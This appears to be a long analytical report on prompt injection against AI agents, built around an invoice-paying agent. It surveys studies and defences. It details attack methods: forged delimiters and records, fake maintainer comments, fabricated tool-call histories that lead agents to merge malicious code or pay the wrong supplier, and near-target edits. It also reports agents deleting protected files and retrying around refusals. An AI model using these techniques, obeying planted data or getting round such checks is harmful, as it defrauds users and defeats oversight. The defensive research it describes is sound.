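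Choi and colleagues call this *probabilistic delimiter injection* and used GPT-5.2 to test how closely the fake delimiters must match real ones. The attack on JSON succeeded in 41.8% of cases with escaped quotation marks and 38.8% with dollar signs, which have no meaning in JSON. The choice of delimiter mattered more on web-page data, where the attack succeeded every time with genuine brackets and in 20% to 53.3% of cases with substitutes.

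The attack's success depended more on a complete record than on correct punctuation. Across six models, a fake record with all the expected fields succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of JSON cases, while stray fields that formed no valid record succeeded in only 11.8% to 20.0%. This fits the idea that the models respond to a record's overall shape. The web survey found that structure helped models ignore planted instructions, but data injection works by forging that structure.

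### Three demonstrations on real agents

The same researchers tried data injection on agents that people use, choosing a different kind of trusted data each time.

A browser agent's page-reading tool typically gives the model a short summary of the page in which each button and piece of text has a number. The agent keeps a separate map from these numbers to the real elements. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of a product's reviews, and an attacker's review contained a fake entry for a "Read More" button with the number that belonged to "Buy Now". When the model tried to open more reviews with the fake button, the agent looked up its number and clicked "Buy Now".

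The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser, all of which numbered elements in order, so the attacker could predict an element's number. Claude in Chrome asked the user for confirmation but didn't identify the element it was about to click. ChatGPT Atlas gave elements random identifiers, and the attack failed.

The accounts agent has the same weakness if it finds supplier numbers by searching a list. Supplier 17 could send an email containing a fake list row that pairs the number 17 with the name of a well-known printer. When the clerk asks the agent to pay the printer, the model may call `pay` with 17. The harness then looks up the correct bank account for supplier 17, and the wrong company gets the money.

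Injected text can mislead an agent about who wrote a comment. Developers often ask a coding agent to apply a fix from a GitHub discussion, where anyone can comment. A careful developer tells the agent to accept only fixes from the project's maintainers. The attacker posts a comment containing text that looks like a second comment, which shows a maintainer's name and role and recommends a command. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all ran the attacker's command.

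An attacker can fake the record of an agent's earlier tool calls. In this attack, the user asks the agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it is safe. The attacker's description of the change contains a fake tool call that fetches the code, followed by a fake result showing harmless code. The model proceeds as if it had already inspected the code, and the agent merges the real change, which is malicious. This also worked on all three coding agents.

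By default, the coding agents asked for the user's approval before they ran a command or merged the change. But they showed the user the model's reasoning, which was based on the forged record and gave a plausible reason to approve. The harness's log is better evidence, because it would contain no call that fetched the code, just as the accounts agent's log would contain only one email, from one sender. An investigator who suspects data injection should compare the model's account of events with the raw tool results.

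These attacks require the attacker to know the format that the agent uses. He can learn it by reading open-source code or running the agent on his own machine. The markers around tool calls are harder to learn if the provider adds them on its own servers. The researchers had to extract these markers from the models, which they say will not always work. They reported the flaws before submitting the paper. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged them, but Nanobrowser had not replied.

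### Tests on the models alone

Choi and colleagues wrote 157 test cases that involve no agent, to separate the models' weakness from that of the agents around them. In each one, a model receives a tool result, such as a list of emails or calendar events, and a simple question about it, like who wrote the first comment or how many events there are. An attack succeeds if the answer contains the attacker's data.

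They also tested two changes to the data. In one, software stripped quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from the fields that outsiders can write to. In the other, it added random characters to field names or used random characters as element identifiers.

| Model | JSON | JSON, characters stripped | Web page | Web page, characters stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 3.0% | 100.0% | 8.3% |
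| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 0.0% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 1.5% | 60.0% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 1.5% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 3.0% | 93.3% | 18.3% |

The models differ much less on JSON than on web pages. The rates in the third column of figures are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on about fifteen attacks. The gaps between models in that column are therefore less certain than they look.

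Stripping characters works, but it damages legitimate data, because web addresses, file paths and many invoice references contain the same characters. On JSON, the models' accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2–84.8% to 67.9–72.3%. On web pages, it fell from nearly 100% to 67.2–80.6%.

Random identifiers are a less burdensome defense. The harness might rename the field `sender` to `sender_f7x9k2`, with a new suffix each time, and tell the model to trust only fields with that suffix. An attacker who writes his email in advance can't know the suffix. A suffix of six lower-case letters or digits has 36^6 possible values, about 2.2 billion. Attacks that used names without the suffix succeeded in at most 3.0% of JSON cases and none of the web cases, and most models answered ordinary questions about as well as before. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell the most, from 81.2% to 74.1% on JSON.

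The protection on web pages depends on keeping the identifiers secret. When the researchers gave the attacker the right one, his success rate returned to between 60% and 100%. On JSON it stayed at 3.0% or below even then, perhaps because the added warning made the models more careful about structure. Random names can also fail when the task doesn't require the model to pick out a particular field. If the clerk asks for the total of all open invoices, for example, the model may include a forged one that has no valid suffix.

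In a full agent without added defences, instruction injection succeeded in 0.2% of attempts against GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model tested, while data injection succeeded in 49.1%. The model had learned to ignore instructions in its data, but not to tell one part of the data from another. Nobody seems to have published the same tests on later models.

### False claims about the user's own task

An attacker doesn't have to forge a record if the agent will accept a plain claim. Zhang and colleagues tested this with their 90 cases of task tampering, keeping the harmful result of each case fixed and varying the belief that the text tried to change. Most beliefs had several wordings, which gave 1,343 attacks, and another 90 attacks combined different reasons.

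The table shows their six beliefs applied to an invoice for which the purchase order lists 3,200 euros and the supplier wants 3,700. The success rates are averages over the five models in the study. The last column shows the rates after the researchers added a filter that uses a model to look for planted text in tool results and remove it.

| Belief under attack | What the invoice might claim | No defence | With the filter |
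|---|---|---|---|
| What to achieve | The agent should pay 3,700 | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| Which rule applies | Company policy adds 500 for delivery | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| What will follow | Paying less will stop deliveries | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| What is possible | The system can't pay less than 3,700 | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| What a record means | The 3,200 on the order excludes delivery | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| What is true now | The order now stands at 3,700 | 18.6% | 12.1% |

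The rows differ modestly without a defence and much more with the filter. In a closer look at two of the models, the filter removed 78% to 85% of the attacks on the objective in full, but only 26% to 34% of those on the last two beliefs. A claim that the order now stands at 3,700 euros reads like ordinary business information, and it would be if it came from the purchasing department. The pattern held when the researchers rewrote the attacks to make them harder to detect.

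The models were also worse at recognising these claims as attacks. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted a planted objective, it explicitly described the text as manipulation in 69.2% of runs. Flagging was least common for false facts and misread records, which Sonnet 4.5 usually resisted because the user had said which record decides the matter. When Sonnet 4.5 or GLM-5 visibly resisted, it cited that authority in about 99% of runs.

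The overall success rates ranged from 11.1% for Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1. They might well be higher when a clerk types only "pay this morning's invoices", because that request doesn't say which record decides the amount. But they might be lower in real attacks, because each test case ensured that the agent would read the planted text and face the decision in question, which a real attacker can't guarantee.

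### Near-target injection

A planted order can also stay close to the user's task. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, call this *near-target prompt injection*. In their example, a user wants a public announcement of a workshop, based on planning notes that give the time as 10 a.m. An attacker could add an order to print a nonsense word instead of the announcement, or an order to give the time as 11 a.m. and change nothing else. A model may reject the first order because it plainly has nothing to do with the announcement, but still follow the second.

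To test this, the researchers had a model generate slightly altered versions of a correct answer, each with an instruction to plant. One set was meant to introduce errors and the other to cause harm, for example by adding the organiser's private phone number. They compared both with ordinary injections, which are aimed at an unrelated goal. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on ten sets of question-answering, summarising and similar tasks.

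| Model | Unrelated goal | Near target, error | Near target, harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

Most of these models are much newer than those in the data injection tests. All are general-purpose except Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained specifically to resist prompt injection. Even so, all three kinds of attack succeeded against it more often than against any other model except DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

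Each attack was a single sentence with no tricky phrasing, and the researchers didn't adapt it to any model. But they gave the generating model the user's request and a correct answer, both of which an outsider would have to guess. They also set the models to reason little or not at all. Three people checked a sample of the intended errors and judged, by majority vote, that 91.3% were actual errors, so a few of the attacks counted as successes may be harmless rewording.

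For estimating losses, the harm column matters more than the error column, because many of the errors would be useless to an attacker. In one banking task, for example, the user wants a recurring payment of 50, and the intended error is to schedule it a day late. The harmful version raises the amount to 51.

Attacks with near targets also succeeded more often in agent tasks. On AgentDojo, GPT-5.6 Sol made the attacker's intended error in 32.4% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 7.5%, compared with 2.3% and 1.5% for unrelated goals. For harmful near targets, the rates were 5.7% and 2.8%. However, Gong and colleagues counted a near-target attack on a tool call as successful as soon as the model made the matching call, while an unrelated attack had to change the simulated environment. This difference may explain part of the gap. The tasks without tools don't have this problem, because the same kind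 of judge assessed all three columns of the table.

These results mean that testing the accounts agent with an absurd instruction, such as one to write a poem, reveals little. The company should test it with invoices that try to change an amount, date or payee within an otherwise normal payment.

### False reports about a robot's surroundings

Robots are a further test because a plan the model accepts may still fail in the physical world. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that plan a robot's actions from a written description of its surroundings. The description lists objects, their positions, what the robot can do with them and the result of its last action. The attacker changes a few of these entries but not the user's request. In one attack in a simulated kitchen, the robot picked up a tomato when the user had asked for bread.

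The study measured how often the plan adopted the attacker's goal and how often the simulation ended in the state the attacker wanted. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the planner, false descriptions changed the plan in 99.1% of cases and the outcome in 45.8%, on average over three simulators. Instructions planted in the same place changed the plan in 80.5% and the outcome in 34.6%. With GPT-5.6-luna, false descriptions changed the plan in 47.6% of cases in one simulator and in more than 90% in the other two.

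Many plans failed because the robot couldn't reach an object or hadn't met a condition for the next action. The robots also performed poorly when nobody interfered. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they completed 25% to 69% of their tasks, and the attack rates cover only those completed tasks.

The study assumes an attacker who can already alter the description, so the attack begins as direct state modification, in the terms used for the accounts agent. The rates measure what happens after the description is altered, not how easy it is to alter. In a single trial, a changed description made a real humanoid robot leave its route and walk towards a computer. The robot's planner received no camera images, and the researchers wrote the description by hand.

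In the accounts office, the harness's checks block some wrong actions, as physical obstacles do for the robot. If false text leads the model to propose a payment to supplier 99, who isn't in the table, the payment fails. If it leads the model to pay the wrong approved supplier, no check stops the payment, just as no obstacle stopped the robot from picking up the tomato.

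## Defences that depend on the model's judgement

Where the harness has no check that would stop a wrong payment, the model or a second model has to detect the problem. A safeguard that relies on this is an *in-model defence*, whether it uses training, prompting or a classifier. These defences have improved a lot, but according to a well-known argument, which starts from a comparison with databases, nobody should treat them as a barrier.

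### Why a model is not a database

In a *parameterised query*, the program first sends the database a query with a placeholder, such as "find the supplier whose name is ?", and the database works out what operations to perform. The program then sends the name. Because the operations are already fixed, the database treats the name purely as data. If the name contains database commands, the database searches for a supplier with that name and doesn't run the commands.

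David C argues that a language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives both as one sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from all of them. In his view, training, marking and detection all try to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly explain in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that separators between the parts of a context are themselves only text, and that planted text can draw the model's attention away from the system prompt.

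This shows that current models offer no guarantee against injection, but not that injection is impossible to eliminate. David C mostly keeps to the weaker claim. He writes that *current* models don't enforce a boundary, and that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate injection. A proof of impossibility would have to apply to useful models, since a model that ignored every email would be immune but useless. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem is not such a proof, because it concerns missing facts rather than how models process text.

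The comparison also overstates the value of separation. A parameterised query doesn't check whether a value is true, so the database will store a fraudster's account number if given one. Likewise, perfect separation in a model wouldn't stop data injection. The clerk wouldn't want perfect separation either, because the agent has to work out which requests in an invoice the clerk has delegated to the supplier, and syntax can't determine that.

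Some researchers have nevertheless tried to build the separation into the model's architecture. A model normally turns a token into the same list of numbers whatever its source. One design adds a second list that encodes the source, such as the system prompt or a tool result. Another, called ASIDE, rotates the lists for data tokens, so that "pay" in an email enters the model as different numbers from "pay" in the clerk's request. Software assigns the source, so an attacker can't change it by imitating a delimiter, as they could with markers in the text. But later layers still mix all the tokens together, and the model has to learn from examples how to use the signal. These designs therefore give the model better information for a learned judgement, but they don't enforce a rule as the database does.

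### Ranking instructions by source

An *instruction hierarchy* is the ranking of roles, such as system and user, that a model learns in training. A developer writes training conversations in which a lower-ranked source contradicts a higher-ranked one. For example, the system prompt might forbid payments to new suppliers while a tool result contains an instruction to make one. Training then favours the answer the model would have given without that instruction. Other conversations contain lower-ranked instructions that don't conflict with higher-ranked ones, such as a user's request for a reply in German, and the model is trained to follow these because it might otherwise learn to ignore its users.

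The hierarchy acts inside the model at every step, so the harness only needs to label each text correctly. But it can't rank two texts with the same label, such as a real email and a forged one in a single tool result. It also does harm if the harness gives a text a label with too much authority. For example, HERMES puts stored memories into the system prompt, where a fraudster's note gets the highest rank.

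*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) studied models that had to settle such conflicts by themselves. The agent had a tool for deleting files, and its memory held two records. One told it to preserve the files, and the other, a forged notice with an official-looking header, told it to delete them. The system prompt didn't prohibit deletion. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro called the deletion tool in every trial.

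The forged header mattered less than one might expect. In a control test, all ten models also carried out a casual request that gave a reason but claimed no authority. So the models were ready to act on whatever was in memory, and the header had not necessarily misled them about the sender's rank. The failure largely disappeared when the system prompt granted only read access and explicitly forbade deletion.

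A lack of information about sources doesn't seem to be the problem either. In four open-weight models, Leong trained a simple classifier to identify from the model's internal activity whether a piece of text was marked as system, user, retrieved or memory text. It was right 97.5% to 100% of the time. Without the role markers, its accuracy fell to chance, so it was probably detecting formatting rather than any notion of trust. The experiments also don't show whether the models use this information when they act. Even a model that did use it could not tell from a memory record whether its claim of authority was genuine, because the attacker wrote the record.

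Over 14,294 trials with varied wording on 29 models, the study's average rate of deletion was 1.21%, 12.9% or 20.2%, depending on which calls were counted. The 1.21% figure includes only calls that named the protected folder or something inside it. The 12.9% figure also includes calls on a parent folder, which would have deleted the protected files too. Leong set the rule for the 1.21% figure in advance and chose the rule for the 12.9% figure after seeing the data.

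### Training on marked data fields

StruQ and its successor SecAlign teach a model a simpler rule. The software puts the user's request in one marked field and outside text in another, and the model learns not to follow any instructions in the second. The software also removes any markers from the outside text, so an attacker can't close that field early by typing one.

The developers then train the model on examples in which the data field contains a planted order. Suppose the user asks for a list of the invoices due this week, and an email in the data field contains an order to pay one of them at once. StruQ trains the model to produce the list. SecAlign gives the model both answers and trains it to make the list more likely relative to the payment. Meta-SecAlign applies SecAlign's method to larger general-purpose models.

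Both methods depend on the model generalising from the injected instructions in its training data to the ones attackers write. They also offer little protection against data injection, which contains no instruction for the model to ignore, and Meta-SecAlign-70B did poorly against near-target injection in the tests by Gong and colleagues.

### Marking text in the prompt

Most companies can't retrain the model they use, but they can change what surrounds the untrusted text. *Spotlighting*, a technique from Microsoft, marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text and tells the model what the marks mean. *Prompt sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so the model doesn't lose track of it. Another method adds security rules to the system prompt. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines spotlighting with hardened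 system prompts and a screening classifier called Prompt Shields.

A mark or a rule works only to the extent that earlier training has trained the model to follow it, and other text in the context can give reasons to ignore it. In the memory study, Leong added four rules to the system prompt, including never to email an address that the user had not supplied in the current session. Seven of nine open-weight models still forwarded email to the attacker, because the rule the attacker had planted looked like a compliance requirement.

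Written rules do better against ordinary mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. When GPT-5.6 Sol received a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. These are the developer's own figures, but they suggest a clear policy is worth writing for the accounts agent, even if it wouldn't stop a determined fraudster.

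### Classifiers and their blind spots

A classifier is a separate model that reads a piece of text and scores how likely it is to be an attack. The harness then blocks any text that scores above a threshold. The attacks a classifier misses depend first on where it is placed.

In Leong's memory tests, filters on the user's request could not catch the malicious document because it came in through a search. Filters on the retrieved documents received it but let it through. One was a classifier built from 60 examples, and the others were small language models acting as judges. Three frontier models flagged the same document when asked to judge it. With one of the small judges, the harness also accepted the document if the judge timed out or gave an unreadable reply, a fault unrelated to the model's intelligence.

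A classifier's threshold is hard to set when attacks are rare. If one invoice in 1,000 is hostile and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of honest ones, it will raise about 20 false alarms for each attack it could catch, and an accounts clerk will soon stop reading the alerts.

A classifier can instead examine what the agent proposes to do. Codex has a feature called Auto-review, in which a second model judges certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. If that model finds a command unsafe, Codex blocks the command and tells the agent not to try anything similar. Code enforces the second model's decision, whereas Claude Code's main model was able to dismiss the warning it received as a false alarm. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round a refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying much the same command, while Astra never tried to get round one.

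A reviewer that screens the agent's actions doesn't need to recognise the attacker's wording. But a false invoice and an honest one can lead to the same tool call, so the reviewer has to read the invoice to tell them apart, and then the attacker's text can mislead the reviewer too.

### Tests by attackers who adapt

By 2025, many of these defences had attack success rates near zero in published tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Attacker Moves Second* that these tests were too easy, because most used a fixed list of old attacks or automatic attacks that nobody had adjusted to the defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences again, ten meant to stop prompt injection and two meant to stop jailbreaks.

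Each of their automated attacks ran a loop in which a program proposed some text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the score to propose something better. For each defence, the researchers chose the version of the loop they thought most likely to work. They also held an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked the systems by hand.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the automated attack |
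|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundary between trusted and outside text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training on marked data fields | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training on pairs of good and bad answers | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
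| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The fixed attacks in AgentDojo had succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 2% of the time, and against the two prompting methods at rates as low as 1%. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded in every scenario.

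MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent proposes the same payment in both runs, MELON treats the payment as coming from the data. An attacker can evade this check by writing text that affects the two runs differently. The classifiers failed because many successful injected texts looked like routine notes about company procedure, and a classifier strict enough to block them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate business mail.

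The study gave its attackers plenty of computing power, and the attack on the classifiers also received each classifier's confidence score. Each success came after a long search, so the percentages don't measure the chance that a single email works. A fraudster writing to the accounts agent learns only whether the money arrives, but he can practise on his own copy if the company uses an open model or a defence that anyone can download. Nasr and colleagues justify the strong attacker by saying that they want to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. That standard is right for a security boundary but somewhat harsh for a filter meant to reduce losses. They accept that classifiers are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

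### Training against a moving attacker

A model can be attacked during training and taught to resist the attacks that succeed, but training on more attacks does not always produce a better defence. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to attack the small model Qwen3-4B. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks, 7,132 from PISmith and 4,282 from RL-Hammer. Against new attacks, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on up to 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of four set-ups.

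The researchers say this happens because the tools find a trick and then reword it thousands of times. Their system, PIPETTE, gives the attacking tool an extra reward for using a technique it hasn't used before. PIPETTE also trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request.

On AgentDojo, standard attacks succeeded against the resulting agents less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers that rewrote their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the researchers had selected because simple attacks worked on them against the unprotected model. These results are far better than those in *The Attacker Moves Second*, though the researchers were testing their own defence, and the models and tasks were different. Training didn't make the agents less useful either. Qwen3-4B completed 61.86% of its ordinary tasks before training and 64.95% after.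 PromptGuard blocked slightly more of one attack by discarding every document it flagged, but the agent then completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) applies the same general idea to large models. GPT-Red is a model trained through self-play to attack other models, and OpenAI trains those models on its attacks. This is closer to what Nasr and colleagues recommend than training on a fixed list of attacks. They point out that in image recognition, training gave meaningful robustness only when the attacks were optimised during training, and even then only against the kinds of attack used.

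### What developers report

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in this way. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of attempts to override higher-ranked instructions. But both the training and these tests used GPT-Red's attacks. Astra did less well on attacks collected by Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests. These figures are for the September 2026 release, and OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November.

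Anthropic also reports results on a Gray Swan benchmark, which Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes. The table compares them with OpenAI's. Each rate is the estimated chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

| Model | 1 attempt, from Anthropic | 15 attempts, from Anthropic | 15 attempts, from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | Not given |
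| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | Not given | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 20.0% | 27.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has two different scores, presumably because the attacks or the settings differed. Comparing 2.0% with 8.5% therefore doesn't show that Opus 5 is four times as robust as Astra.

Gray Swan has since begun to publish results itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon did best on prompt injection, with attack success rates of 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models were close behind, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last at 94.3%. The low rates in the table may not apply to an open model that a company hosts itself.

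Attack success rates also vary with the kind of task. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. Opus 5 did better on similar tasks, with no successful attacks in any of 129 browser scenarios, according to Anthropic figures reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

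A test in which every attack fails shows only that the model resisted the attacks tried. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a commissioned test of Claude Code's auto mode in which no injection succeeded in 720 runs. Rehberger's "confused environment" attack then worked in most of his runs.

### Two hundred attempts at 0.5%

A success rate of 0.5% means that the defence stops 199 attacks out of 200. But a fraudster who can send one invoice can send 200. If `p` is the chance that one attempt succeeds and `n` is the number of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

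`1 − (1 − p)^n`

The term `(1 − p)^n` is the chance that every attempt fails. With `p = 0.005` and `n = 200`, it is 0.995^200, or about 0.37, so the fraudster succeeds at least once with a probability of about 63%. At the 0.2% reported for Opus 5, the probability would be 33%. To keep it below 1%, the company would need a `p` of about 1 in 20,000.

The formula assumes that attempts are *independent*, meaning that each has the same chance of success whatever happened to the others, but real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates of attacks on that older model as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

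The likely reason is that a benchmark averages over easy and hard scenarios. In an extreme case, attacks might always succeed in one scenario out of 200 and never succeed in the others. A single attempt in a randomly chosen scenario would then have a 0.5% chance of success, and making 200 attempts in that scenario would not raise it. The figures for Opus 5 fit this pattern. If attempts were independent, the success rate within 15 attempts would be 3.0%, but it was 2.0%.

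The attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. He can learn from his failures, as the PIPETTE tests show, and he can reuse a success. Many companies run the same model, so an invoice that deceives one accounts agent may well deceive the next, and he can send the 200 invoices to different offices. The 63% is best read as an illustration of how a small success rate adds up over many attempts, not as a forecast.

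A real boundary can fail, since an attacker could guess the authentication code on a supplier record with a probability of 1 in 2^128. The code is still a boundary because even 200 billion guesses would barely improve his chances, and clever wording wouldn't help him. Repeated attempts and clever wording do, however, improve his chances against an in-model defence.

The company can at least make repeated attacks harder. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine his attack, and his early failures may reveal him. If the harness stops processing a supplier's mail after three suspicious invoices, `n` is 3 for that sender. With a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, the formula gives a 1.5% chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

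### Judging what no rule captures

A company that relies on code alone can enforce only what someone was able to specify. Leong also tested a monitor outside the model that checked signatures and limited which files a request could affect. It rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and nothing outside the permitted files was deleted in 1,350 trials. But when a request came from a program with valid permission, permitted files were deleted in 31 of 42 trials. The monitor could check whether the program was allowed to delete those files, but not whether anyone wanted them deleted.

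The accounts agent faces the same difficulty with the emergency repair that has no purchase order. Every fixed check might pass, but a model could still notice that the bill is for a lift repair when the office is on the ground floor, or that a supplier who has always billed for paper is now billing for plumbing. Nobody would write a rule for each of these cases, and a rule that refused every bill without a purchase order would leave real repairs unpaid.

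In-model defences can also reduce losses by a large factor. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by VentureBeat, 31.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded without added safeguards and 0.5% with them. If the same rates applied to 1,000 fraudulent invoices a year, the number paid would drop from 315 to 5. Invoices above 5,000 euros need a person's approval, so the company's maximum loss would fall from about 1.6 million euros to 25,000.

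The second figure depends on the attackers being no better than those in Anthropic's tests. The ceiling of 5,000 euros per payment holds regardless of the attackers' skill, because the harness applies it however convincing the invoice is. If the company can't afford to lose 25,000 euros, or doubts the 0.5%, it can lower the ceiling and have a person read more of the invoices.

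## Defences enforced in code

A company can put other rules in the harness alongside the 5,000-euro ceiling. If the harness runs an action `a` only when

`policy(a) = allow`

then a forbidden action doesn't happen, whatever the model outputs, and nobody has to estimate how often an email will deceive the model. This assurance has three conditions:

- *The policy is right.* It has to forbid everything the company wants to prevent.
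- *The labels are right.* Some policies depend on where a value came from, so the harness's record of its origin must be true.
- *Every action passes the check.* A check on `pay` is useless if the agent has some other tool that moves money.

A design can use operating-system terms without meeting these conditions. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "hypervisor" that audits each tool call before it runs. The auditor is a second language model that doesn't receive the outside text. This makes it harder to deceive, but its verdict is still a model's judgement. If it objects, the agent proposes one corrected call, which runs without another audit. AgentVisor cut the attack success rate to 0.65% and lowered utility by only 1.45% on average. These are excellent results for an in-model defence, but they don't guarantee that any given attack will fail.

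### Least privilege and sandboxes

Under *least privilege*, each program gets only the permissions its job requires. Microsoft advises designers to assume that a model's mistake or an attacker's injection can trigger any action the agent can take for its user. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

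The accounts agent needs to read one mailbox, but many mail logins also allow sending, forwarding and deleting. A read-only login prevents both the agent and the fraudster from doing any of these. Permissions can also vary by task. If the clerk asks only which invoices are due this week, the harness can start a session without access to `pay`.

A model can choose the tools for a task if it chooses before reading any untrusted text. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) used AgentDojo to test a filter that has the model first discard the tools that the user's request doesn't require. They reported that successful attacks on GPT-4o fell from 152 to 20. The filter can't stop an attacker from misusing a tool that the task needs, such as `pay` in a session for paying invoices.

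A *sandbox* limits the files, programs and network addresses that a process can reach. The accounts harness could open attachments in a process with its own empty folder and no network connection. A malicious PDF that took over the reader couldn't reach the supplier table or the internet. But payments have to leave the sandbox to have any effect, and limiting what a process can reach doesn't separate good payments from bad ones.

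Both measures cost little when the agent never needed the access. The harder designs begin where it does.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits combinations of powers. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes state or communicates externally.

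In Meta's example, a spam email tells an assistant to collect private messages and send them to the attacker. The attack works only if the assistant reads mail from untrusted senders, has access to private data, and can send messages without a person checking them first. Removing any one of these conditions stops the attack.

The accounts agent has all three, since it reads strangers' invoices [A], uses the company's payment system [B] and moves money [C]. It couldn't do its job without [B]. Without [A], it could work only from records that staff had typed in, which would leave them with most of the work. The practical choice is to restrict [C], so that the agent prepares payments and something more reliable releases them. Meta accepts a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

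The rule is easy to apply at a design meeting, but it is coarse, since an agent that can pay only 200 known suppliers and one that can pay anybody both count as [C]. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and doesn't claim that it covers the agent's own mistakes or lesser harms such as misinformation in a reply.

Meta describes a new session as one with a fresh context window, but this doesn't empty the agent's memory. Suppose Monday's session reads a fraudulent email and saves a note, and Tuesday's session reads no email but loads the note. Unless the harness excludes notes that came from outsiders, Tuesday's session has all three properties, even though it appears to have only [B] and [C].

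### A plan fixed before the agent reads

A *plan-then-execute* design lets the agent read untrusted text but prevents that text from changing which steps it takes. The model writes the whole plan from the user's request, and software carries it out. For the accounts agent, the plan might be:

1. Fetch this morning's invoices.
2. Extract the order number and amount from each.
3. Compare them with the purchase order.
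4. If they match, call `pay`.

If an invoice contains an instruction to email the supplier table to a stranger, the instruction has no effect because the plan has no step that sends email.

In *SPA*, a planner writes one complete plan per request, in a small language whose branches and loops software can check in advance. An interpreter then runs the plan and can't add, remove or reorder steps. If the plan fails a check, SPA stops without requesting another, because the planner could otherwise keep revising an unsafe plan until the checker accepted it.

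An attacker can also influence a planner through the descriptions of the installed tools. ACE, a related design, hides these from the planner, which instead works from invented descriptions of the tools that the request seems to need. Software then matches the invented descriptions to the real tools. SPA offers the same option, but many tasks fail when it is used because the matching fails.

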